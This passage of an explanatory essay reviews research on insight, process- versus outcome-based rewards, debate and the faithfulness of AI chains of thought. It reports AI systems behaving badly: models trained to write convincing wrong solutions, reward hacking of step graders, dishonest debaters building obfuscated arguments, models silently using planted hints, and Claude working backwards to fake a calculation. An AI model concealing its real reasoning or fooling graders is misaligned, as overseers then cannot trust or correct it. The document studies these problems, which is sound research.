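When the 32 problems were compared individually, thinking aloud significantly reduced success on only three, but two of these were verbal insight problems. In one of them, water lilies double every day and cover a lake on day 60, and students had to work out when they covered half of it (day 59). Of the students who worked in silence, 70 percent solved it, compared with 48 percent of those who thought aloud. The distinction between spatial and verbal problems doesn't explain this drop. However, one or two such results would be likely by chance in 32 comparisons, and an earlier experiment with the same two verbal problems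 found no such effect.

Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025), in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, found a much larger effect. In their insight problem, people had to move one line in a five-line drawing of a deer so that the deer faced another way. 57 percent succeeded in silence, but only 13 percent succeeded while thinking aloud. In their non-insight problem, people had to replace letters with digits to make a sum correct, and thinking aloud raised success from 30 to 80 percent.

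These differences are too large to dismiss as chance, even with only 30 people in each group. But the experiment used only one problem of each kind, and the insight problem was again the spatial one. Macchi and colleagues also asked people to explain their procedure, which even Ericsson and Simon expected to change how people think. *The impact of different verbalization protocols on insight problem solving*, a student thesis by Nkenguruke (2026), compared silence, thinking aloud and explaining. It found no significant difference in success, but it had only 28 participants.

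Putting thoughts into words therefore probably hurts performance on some problems, especially spatial ones, and helps on others. The experiments don't show that insight generally depends on silence. A research group could let people work silently and ask for an argument afterwards, though the argument might not show where the idea came from. Maier's participants could explain how the swinging string worked without mentioning the hint that had helped them.

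### How far to trust a sudden answer

Poincaré felt certain on the bus but still checked his idea when he got home. In 2016, Carola Salvi and colleagues tested how often such sudden solutions are right. In one kind of puzzle they used, people saw three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and looked for a word that goes with all of them ("apple"). They then said whether the answer had come suddenly or step by step. According to Big Think's *‘A-ha!’ Moments vs. Analysis*, 93.7 percent of the sudden answers were correct, compared with 78.3 percent of the step-by-step ones.

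Insight can produce more reliable answers without solving more problems. People who relied on it often ran out of time without answering, whereas people working step by step could submit a guess based on unfinished work. Suppose one person answers 10 of 20 puzzles and gets 9 right, while another answers 15 and gets 12 right. The second person has solved more puzzles, even though the first person's answers are more reliable.

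The feeling of insight can also mislead. In a 2020 experiment by Laukkonen and others, 300 people judged whether statements were true. Some statements contained a scrambled word, as in "ithlium is the lightest of all metals", which people had to unscramble first. They rated statements, even false ones, as more likely to be true after solving the scrambled word, especially if the solution came with a feeling of insight, although that feeling had nothing to do with the evidence for the statement. In a 2022 study, Hilary Grimmer, Laukkonen and others induced false insights. They showed people lists of related words, then gave them anagrams that resembled another word on the same theme. People often gave that wrong word with a feeling of insight, though a weaker one than for correct answers.

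A feeling of insight may be a good reason to test an idea, but it can't replace the test. Salvi's figure of 93.7 percent comes from puzzles with short, definite answers that people can check almost immediately, and nobody has a comparable figure for scientific hunches.

### From puzzles to working laboratories

Metcalfe and Wiebe, like Schooler and colleagues, used puzzles as a small-scale model of scientific insight. They needed problems that many people could solve in a few minutes, so they chose ones that required no specialist knowledge. People who attempt the rope problem already know what a rope is made of, whereas Darwin had to learn a great deal about fossils, animal breeding and population, and no experimenter could tell him when he had the right answer. Ormerod and Ross add that creative work more often involves uncertainty than sudden confidence.

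In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four molecular biology laboratories, where he interviewed the researchers and recorded their weekly meetings. In much of the reasoning he heard, several scientists worked through a problem together. One would present a result, another would question her interpretation, and a third might suggest a different explanation or an experiment to decide between the existing ones.

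The scientists often used analogies, but seldom surprising ones. Dunbar counted 99 in 16 meetings, and only two came from outside biology. A researcher with a puzzling gene would usually compare it with another gene in the same organism or a similar gene in a different organism. Two laboratories had the same problem with proteins sticking to a filter. In one laboratory, where everyone had similar expertise, the members spent weeks testing possible remedies. In the other, people from different backgrounds compared the problem with ones they had met before and solved it in a single meeting.

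These meetings give some support to factored cognition, since people put partial ideas into words and others improved them. But everyone heard the whole discussion, so a person could link two remarks that nobody had connected before. Workers who each saw only one small question would have less chance to make such connections.

Dunbar's method had the opposite bias to a puzzle experiment, because recordings of meetings capture reasoning that people say aloud and would miss an idea that came to someone alone the night before. The laboratories he studied were also mostly extending established biology, not replacing its basic concepts. But he found that scientists often forgot the analogies they had used at a meeting, so a later account that gave only the problem and its solution could make an ordinary conversation sound like a flash of insight.

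## What requiring readable steps costs in AI experiments

The biologists Dunbar studied could all hear the whole problem, but experiments on readable steps have often given each worker only a fragment of a task. Other experiments have rewarded a language model for sound steps or for right answers, then measured how many problems it solved and how well people could check its work. The earliest experiments used people in place of machines.

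### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought had people write programs in relay. According to *solving math problems by relay*, each player spent ten minutes on a problem and then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen any of the earlier work. The groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

One player sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and needed the whole ten minutes to read it. If reading takes eight of every ten minutes, 30 players will spend a combined five hours to do one hour of new work. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained task. For one problem about prime numbers, the group needed a fast way to test whether a number was prime, which the player could write without understanding the rest.

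An organiser concluded little about factored cognition, because the problems, the teams or the software could have caused the difficulty. The discussion of the relay also mentions an experiment in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps by discouraging them from experimenting.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

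Ought (2020) later tested whether people could check an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and quotations, and another expert chose quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step, such as a smaller claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely that claim was to be true, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

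Ought analysed 49 arguments of about four steps each, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. People who saw only the main claim could do no better than guess. People who judged the arguments step by step accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones. But Ought chose the pass mark after the judging, looking for one that let few false claims through. With another plausible pass mark, the judges accepted 12 true claims and 9 false ones.

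Some of the mistakes came from dividing the argument into smaller claims. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political message. Judges overlooked this difference, and the opposing expert couldn't expose it because no quotation could show that evidence was missing.

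The method also rejected true claims when the evidence was spread out. A review may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film seem avant-garde without using the word, and a few short quotations from it won't give the same impression. A scientist who has read 50 papers and finds a theory unconvincing may have the same trouble defending her opinion one step at a time.

### Rewarding steps or answers

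*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of training on school arithmetic. Some versions of a DeepMind model learned from whether their final answers were right, and others imitated full solutions that people had written. People then checked the steps behind some of the correct answers, because a model can get the right answer from a wrong step, such as multiplying two by two when it should add them.

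For each test question, the model wrote 96 solutions. It then either chose the most common answer or used a separate network to score the solutions. This network is called a reward model because its scores can also serve as rewards in training.

| How the model learned | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
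| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | Answer-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Scores from an answer-trained grader | Answer-trained grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then scores from a step-trained grader | Step-trained grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Learning from human steps barely changed the number of wrong answers, but it made the reasoning behind correct answers much sounder. The figures for flawed steps are rough because the people checking the steps often disagreed. The 12.4 percent in the table would be 2.1 percent if both checkers had to find a mistake, and 22.8 percent if one was enough.

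The most surprising result is in the fifth row. That grader learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would reach the right answer, and nobody had labelled any steps for it. Yet its predictions agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the final answers it had learned from, probably because a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer. At least in arithmetic, rewards based on outcomes can teach a system to judge steps.

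Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that grading individual steps had a larger advantage on harder mathematics. They trained one grader on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and another on final answers. The step-trained grader estimated the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, while a single step at 0.3 keeps the score at or below 0.3.

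A fixed model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a grader picked one. The step-trained grader picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. On a separate set of recent science and mathematics exam questions, it did so 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the answer-trained grader and 61.3 percent for choosing the most common answer. Its lead over the answer-trained grader was smaller on the hardest part of this set, which came from mathematics competitions, at 53.2 percent to 49.1 percent.

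Lightman and colleagues think labeling each step helped because the labels show where a solution went wrong. If a 20-step solution ends in a wrong answer, a grader trained only on final answers has to infer which step was wrong. They suggest that Uesato's team saw little difference in final answers because it had relatively few step labels. A small number of step labels works about as well as a large number of answer labels, and step labels do better when there are more of them.

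They called their result a "negative alignment tax" because methods that make AI safer often make it perform worse, and this one made it perform better. But the people who judged the steps knew the correct final answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would judge steps when nobody knows the answer, which is when Ought most wants to supervise steps. The model writing the solutions also never trained on the grader's scores, so it had no chance to learn how to fool the grader.

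### Right answers that people couldn't check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve school problems and rewarded it only for right answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct did so reliably before the training, but they became slower and less accurate as it went on.

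Kirchner and colleagues then added a much smaller language model as a checker. The large model alternated between a helpful role, in which it earned reward for convincing the checker with correct solutions, and a sneaky role, in which it earned reward for convincing the checker with wrong ones. They then trained the checker on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

By the end of training, people could check the helpful solutions as well as they could at the start, and many more of the solutions were right. But the model was still less accurate than the one trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a "legibility tax".

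The result depended on the size of the checker. A checker whose basic training used a thousandth as much computing power as the large model's worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. With a checker as powerful as the large model, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. People checking a machine's scientific argument can't choose how much less capable they are than the machine.

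Training also made the sneaky solutions harder for the contractors to catch, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the loss of accuracy by letting a model solve the problem without having to make its reasoning readable, then write a separate proof for people to check. That would suit people who only want to justify the answer, but not those who want to read the reasoning that found it.

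### DeepSeek-R1 and the price of one language

The Chinese company DeepSeek used rewards for answers on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a model, R1-Zero, on mathematics, programming and logic problems without first showing it examples of step-by-step reasoning. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required place, but the content of that reasoning did not affect the reward.

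R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. The training method then compared each attempt's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and each earns 1 point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes everything in a right attempt more likely and everything in a wrong one less likely. If a wrong attempt has nine good steps and one mistake, training therefore makes all ten less likely, although over many questions the good steps should turn up more often in right attempts.

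R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its reasoning became much longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument.

DeepSeek built the released model, R1, partly to fix this. Training began with thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), some were R1-Zero outputs that people had filtered and corrected. DeepSeek also added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. An answer meant to be in English earned an extra 0.9 if 180 of its 200 words were English.

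The language reward made the model perform slightly worse in DeepSeek's tests. But *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the finished R1's AIME score as 79.8 percent, a little above R1-Zero's. R1 had much more training of other kinds, so its score doesn't prove that making the steps readable did no harm to performance, but it does suggest that the loss from using a single language was small enough to make up elsewhere. The reward was based only on counting words, though, so a bad argument written entirely in English would have received the full language reward.

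DeepSeek had also tried rewarding steps and given it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises its reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a network to grade steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the model being trained learns to raise its score without reasoning better. DeepSeek would also have had to keep retraining the grader.

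DeepSeek also suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit the model. R1-Zero shows that a model can do very well without worked examples, but DeepSeek published no comparison with an equally large effort to reward individual reasoning steps. Its account is good evidence that step rewards were troublesome in early 2025, but weaker evidence that they can't work.

### Making step graders harder to fool

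Later work supports DeepSeek's complaint about graders. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that step graders usually did badly on mathematics harder than the two collections used by Uesato's and Lightman's teams. Language models simply told to criticise each step did better. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a model trained directly on a grader's scores can exploit the grader's systematic mistakes, so the method makes step-level supervision depend on a verifier.

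Another approach replaces the grader with ordinary code. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has a program check each step against its declared inputs and outputs. If a step should turn a list of measurements into one number, the program can reject a sentence or another list. Persuasive wording doesn't affect this check, but a wrong number could still pass it.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also points out that when a model acts in the world, unlike in mathematics, nobody can say for certain whether a single action was correct. Researchers instead estimate the action's value from the eventual outcome, so a step reward calculated this way is an outcome reward divided among the steps. In research, for example, a decision to repeat an experiment might look wasteful or wise depending on the result.

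*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses this connection. A model examines someone else's solution step by step and predicts whether the final answer is correct. It is rewarded only for the prediction, but checking the steps carefully makes a correct prediction more likely, so its checking improves too. This builds on the surprising result from Uesato and colleagues. The method works less well when a solution reaches the right answer through bad steps, because the model can then get its reward by overlooking them.

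*BioPRM* (2026) applies step grading to biological protocols. It judges each step, names the type of any error and judges the protocol as a whole. For example, a protocol would fail if it threw away a liquid in step 4 that it needed in step 7. Catching such errors could prevent a wasted week in the laboratory, but a consistent protocol may still test a useless idea.

The 2026 work hasn't shown that requiring readable steps has no drawbacks, but most of it no longer treats rewarding steps and rewarding answers as alternatives. It uses outcomes or fixed checks to keep the step grader reliable. This is less ambitious than Ought's hope of supervising steps where outcomes are unavailable, because these methods work best where something else can confirm the result.

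### A million steps without an error

Even a system that is very good at each step will fail if the chain is long enough. If each step is correct 99.9 percent of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 steps are all correct is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

Repeating each step helps enormously. If three workers try it independently and the majority wins, the step goes wrong only when at least two of them do. With an error rate e of 0.001, and supposing that wrong workers all give the same wrong answer, the chance of this is

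3e²(1 − e) + e³ ≈ 0.000003

The chance that all 1,000 steps succeed is then about 99.7 percent. For a million steps, taking a majority of three at each step gets every step right only about 5 percent of the time, but a majority of five does so about 99 percent of the time. In the earlier example with 781 workers, taking a majority of five on each piece would raise the chance of getting everything right from about 0.04 percent to about 99 percent.

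Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, put this into practice with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, asked a language model for each move separately, giving it the current position and a strategy. MAKER repeated each request until one move had been proposed three more times than any other.

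This is cheaper than always asking five times, because three matching replies are enough. If each reply is right with probability p and all wrong replies agree, the right move wins with a probability of

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

When p is 0.999, about one vote in a billion goes wrong, so voting would solve the whole puzzle about 99.9 percent of the time. MAKER solved it without an error.

This largely answers the objection that long chains of small steps must fail. But the puzzle suits voting unusually well, because every position has one correct next move and replies are easy to compare. Two good scientists may divide the same question differently, and counting identical replies wouldn't settle which division is better. People also already knew a strategy that solves the puzzle, so the experiment tested how reliably a model can carry out a plan, not whether it can find one.

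Voting also can't remove mistakes that the voters share. Suppose that at some step the model gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right answer otherwise. A majority of five is right about 32 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2 percent. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that a few moves needed many more votes than the rest, which suggested shared errors. To reduce these, MAKER discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, among other warning signs, before counting votes. This helps when a wrong reply also looks unusual, but it wouldn't have helped eighteenth-century chemists voting on phlogiston, because most would have given the same wrong answer in a normal-looking reply.

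### When nobody can find the flaw

Voting deals with honest mistakes, but in 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that arguments built to mislead are a harder problem. They were testing debate, a method in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a human judge decides, though they used people as the debaters. The debaters break their arguments into smaller claims, choose one to argue about, and repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough to judge. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the flaw in a false argument, even one too long to read in full.

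They use RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. It is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes that nobody has made public. A standard test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can deny this by splitting the possible factors into a million ranges and claiming of each one that it contains no factor. One or two of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. A judge who checked 1,000 ranges at random would have at most about a 0.2 percent chance of finding a false claim.

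The dishonest debater can also accuse the honest one of hiding a mistake in the proof that the test works. The judge then has two long arguments, and every step she checks in either one looks sound. Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could probably see through this trick, because finding factors is known to be hard. But they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. There was no easy way to find the flaw without checking every claim.

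A debater can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. She picks a smaller claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it's wrong. She assumes the claim, uses it to support her answer and repeats the process. If her answer is wrong and she makes ten independent claims, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 1,000. At least one is almost certainly false, but it may be that neither debater knows which one.

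This is a serious problem for supervising steps, because a system rewarded for arguments people accept could learn to write arguments like these. A supervisor could safely rely on an argument short enough to check completely, or on one whose conclusion would still hold if a few steps were wrong. Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

They also found that honest arguments could be very long. An expert may be rightly 90 percent sure of an answer because of concepts and instincts developed over years. To convince a layperson, she has to replace these with small steps, and in some of the physics debates the judge would have had to be at least 99 percent sure of each step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same problem for machines. A calculation may be short if another AI system checks it, but far too long to produce in a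 form people can judge. So requiring readable steps may lower accuracy by a few points and also rule out some correct conclusions altogether.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a partial remedy. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the problem as an imbalance, because the dishonest strategy takes little computation but answering it can take an impossible amount. In the new version, one system, the prover, divides the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, not find the false one. The prover can then dispute one of these estimates.

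Suppose one of 100 claims is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 99 percent probability of being true. A dishonest prover needs to find a claim for which this is a bad estimate, but it can't. The estimator can therefore reject the conclusion without locating the mistake.

The support for this method is a mathematical proof, not an experiment with people or language models. The proof assumes that an honest prover can find an argument whose conclusion doesn't change when the estimates change slightly. An argument built on many separate pieces of evidence might meet this condition, but a long proof in which every step has to be right might not, so the method could still reject some true conclusions.

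### Reconstructing the reasoning in published papers

Barnes and Christiano point out that even an honest debater may have to argue for her conclusion in a different way from how she reached it. Scientific papers often do this too. *ARCHE* (2025) tests whether language models can reconstruct the reasoning in such papers. A model reads a paper, identifies its main idea and lays out the reasoning behind it as a chain of small steps.

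Each step must be one of three kinds of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished. Deduction applies a rule to a case, as when astronomers calculated where an unseen planet must be if it was disturbing Uranus. Induction draws a general rule from several cases. Abduction combines a puzzling fact with existing knowledge to suggest an explanation, as Le Verrier did when he first supposed that the planet existed. In *ARCHE*'s format, each step draws one statement from two others, so a reader can check it separately.

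Such a chain could help a supervisor find a weak step in a paper too long to check closely. But the format records an abduction only after someone has thought of the explanation. A model that reconstructed Kekulé's 1865 paper well would recover his evidence for the benzene ring, but not whatever first made him think of a ring.

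## Whether a model's written reasoning is its real reasoning

People need only a sound argument to check a language model's answer, but they also need its chain of thought to be faithful if they want to know how the model found the answer or whether something improper influenced it.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can read a large network well enough to compare its computation directly with its chain of thought, so researchers influence the answer in a way they control and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. The researchers ask again, adding a sentence that says a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, they conclude that the added sentence changed its answer. If the chain of thought never mentions the professor, it has left out something that affected the answer.

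The best-known test of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent of the time. Written reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Rewarding right answers in training made the written reasoning only a little more faithful before the improvement levelled off. When reinforcement learning made a model rely on hints more, the model still mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

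Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and they changed 10,276 answers. The models acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning in 69.7 percent of those cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The rate depended a lot on the kind of hint and very little on the model's size.

| What the hint told the model | Share of changed answers where the text acknowledged it |
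|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The marking program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that he used a looser standard for what counted as acknowledging a hint. Marking the same answers a second way raised the overall figure to 82.6 percent and one model's score from 68.3 to 98.9 percent. The tests are good evidence that models often fail to mention things that influenced their answers, but no single number measures how faithful a model's written reasoning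 is.

A simple keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought, so outside scientists usually can't read the more informative text.

### Hints in emails and files

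An AI research assistant would get much of its information from files, messages and search results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with this kind of information. For example, they asked about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and let the model learn whether the user was liberal or conservative. This information came either from the user's message or from a tool, such as one that fetches emails, and could be a plain summary of the user's views or raw material the model had to interpret.

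They then counted how often an answer followed the user's preference without the chain of thought recording a decision to do so:

silent influence = F × (1 − V)

F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision. If F is 50 percent and V is 40 percent, then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, of all answers follow the preference without stating the decision in their reasoning.

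In all 15 models, V was lower when the information came from a tool rather than a user message, and also when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across the models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap.

This standard is stricter than Young's, because a chain could mention the user's politics and still count as silent if it never stated a decision to tailor the answer. But the pattern is worrying for research, because an assistant might learn from a team's emails which result they hope for, then favour that result when interpreting unclear data. Gema and colleagues tested opinions, not data analysis, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

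### How a model adds 36 and 59

In a few cases, researchers have traced part of a model's computation. They look for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that stand for something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then suppress or replace a feature to see whether the answer changes as expected.

In 2025, researchers did this while Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two calculations running side by side. One estimated the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer must end in 5. Together, the two results gave 95.

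When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This method, taught in schoolbooks, is correct, but it isn't what they had seen inside the network. The model had learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and had separately learned to do addition as training adjusted its weights to predict the right number.

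Other models may use different methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that rises as it turns. They propose that the models add by combining rotations, a method few people would say they use to add 36 and 59. It is similar to adding five hours to nine o'clock by turning the hour hand to two.

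The model wrote its account of the sum after it had answered, whereas a chain of thought comes first and may help to produce the answer. But a chain of thought can also misrepresent how the model got its answer. The researchers who studied addition asked the same model to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It couldn't calculate the cosine, and when someone suggested that the final answer was 4, it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. A reader would have seen an ordinary calculation that happened to agree with the suggestion. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the steps it wrote, and a wrong suggestion didn't change the result.

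### Why long problems may force reasoning into text

A network can use a hint without writing anything down, but a long calculation may take too many steps for that. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers each time they produce a word or word fragment. Each layer can use the results of the layers before it.

Suppose a problem needs 1,000 steps, each depending on the previous one, and each layer can do one step. A model with 100 layers would have to go through them at least ten times. It can carry its latest results from one pass to the next only by writing something, so it would have to write at least nine fragments before the answer. In practice it would need many more, because one fragment carries very little information.

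Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make this argument precise by defining opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without any intermediate step that people could interpret. They calculated upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and released a program that calculates them for other networks.

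This is encouraging for science, where hard problems often take long chains of reasoning. A model might not mention that a professor's opinion changed its answer, but it would have trouble working through a long proof without writing down any intermediate results. The hint tests therefore measure faithfulness on tasks where the model has little need to write out its reasoning.

But the argument shows only that some information has to pass through the text. The words could have a meaning that readers don't know, or the useful part could be surrounded by pages that don't affect the answer. DeepSeek's first reasoning model had already mixed English and Chinese in the middle of arguments, which showed that training for correct answers doesn't keep the text easy to read.

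Researchers have removed written steps from models' reasoning to test how much the answers depend on them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that in most general-purpose models, fewer than 18 percent of the steps were necessary to the answer. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason with reinforcement learning, the figure was between 74 and 88 percent on five of six tasks. DeepSeek-R1's steps also mattered, but those of some other reasoning models were mostly unnecessary. This fits poorly with the view that reinforcement learning makes reasoning opaque, since the models whose steps mattered most had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

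Other experiments suggest that a model's written reasoning is not always its real reasoning. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study in which 30 to 60 percent of the steps written by reasoning models had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. In another experiment, models could solve some problems after writing only a string of dots. Dots let a network do more calculations in parallel, but the network still can't carry out a chain of dependent steps longer than its number of layers.

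Removing a step is an imperfect test as well. If a model solves a problem in two ways that give the same answer, deleting either one doesn't change the result, although both may be real reasoning. Comparing the wording of chains of thought can also mislead. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) looked at cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The two chains of thought were 96 percent as similar as chains that led to the same answer. This similarity suggests the answer often changed for a reason the text didn't give, but a single "not" can reverse an argument and leave nearly every other word in place.

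### Reasoning in internal vectors

A model could also be designed to reason without writing out its steps. On each pass, an ordinary model's last layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, which the program uses to choose one word or fragment. Only that word or fragment is fed back in as input. In December 2024, researchers at Meta introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which feeds the whole vector back in instead. They trained it first on written steps, then gradually replaced those steps with vectors.

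A vector can carry far more information than a word. Coconut used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 word fragments, so each fragment it wrote carried at most 16 bits, while each vector contained 768 numbers. The Meta team thought a vector could keep several possible next steps open at once, whereas a written sentence usually describes only one. Coconut solved 97 percent of logic puzzles that required planning, compared with 78 percent for a version that wrote its steps. It did worse on school mathematics, solving 34 percent of problems compared with 43 percent for the version that wrote its steps.

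Other researchers have since built models that run the same layers repeatedly before producing each word. Such models could do the 1,000-step calculation without writing anything down. Coconut doesn't show that large models would gain much from this, since GPT-2 was tiny by current standards and written reasoning still did better on mathematics. But if such models become better at research, developers will have to choose between better results and steps that people can read.

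People could predict part of this change. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a version of the measure that people can calculate before training begins, from plans for how to design, train and run the model. They found that it has grown slowly in recent open-weight models, mostly in line with the number of layers. They want developers to track and report it.

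The measure would miss some losses of readability, because ordinary reinforcement learning can change what a model writes without affecting the measure. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

### Concepts a model could put into words

Even an ordinary model does some reasoning that never reaches the page. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues describe a way to find some of it. They call their tool the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in the network's activity would affect the words the model produces then or later, averaged over a thousand texts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

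word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the activity at that layer, J is its average effect on the last layer, and W turns the last layer's activity into a score for every word. The highest-scoring words form a short list of what the activity would tend to make the model say.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such replacements produced the expected answer 70 percent of the time.

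The model could also do one thing internally while writing another. The researchers asked it to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2. As the model copied the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though the written text revealed nothing about the calculation.

These patterns accounted for no more than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity, but tasks that required reporting or combining information depended on them. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so much of its knowledge of Spanish worked without the pattern it used to report the language.

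This resembles tacit knowledge in people, who can also speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Gurnee and colleagues compare it to a theory of the human brain in which only a small share of its activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning. They take no position on whether models have conscious experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, says the result can't settle that question.

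The lens could help people check a chain of thought, for example by showing that a suggested answer was active while the text was about something else. It might also recover some of the reasoning in a model that passes vectors to itself. But it mainly finds concepts that a single word or fragment can name. A new scientific concept might have no such word, so the lens could be least able to show the reasoning people most want to read. The method also worked poorly for small numbers, where replacing one pattern with another often failed.

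### People's reports of their own reasoning

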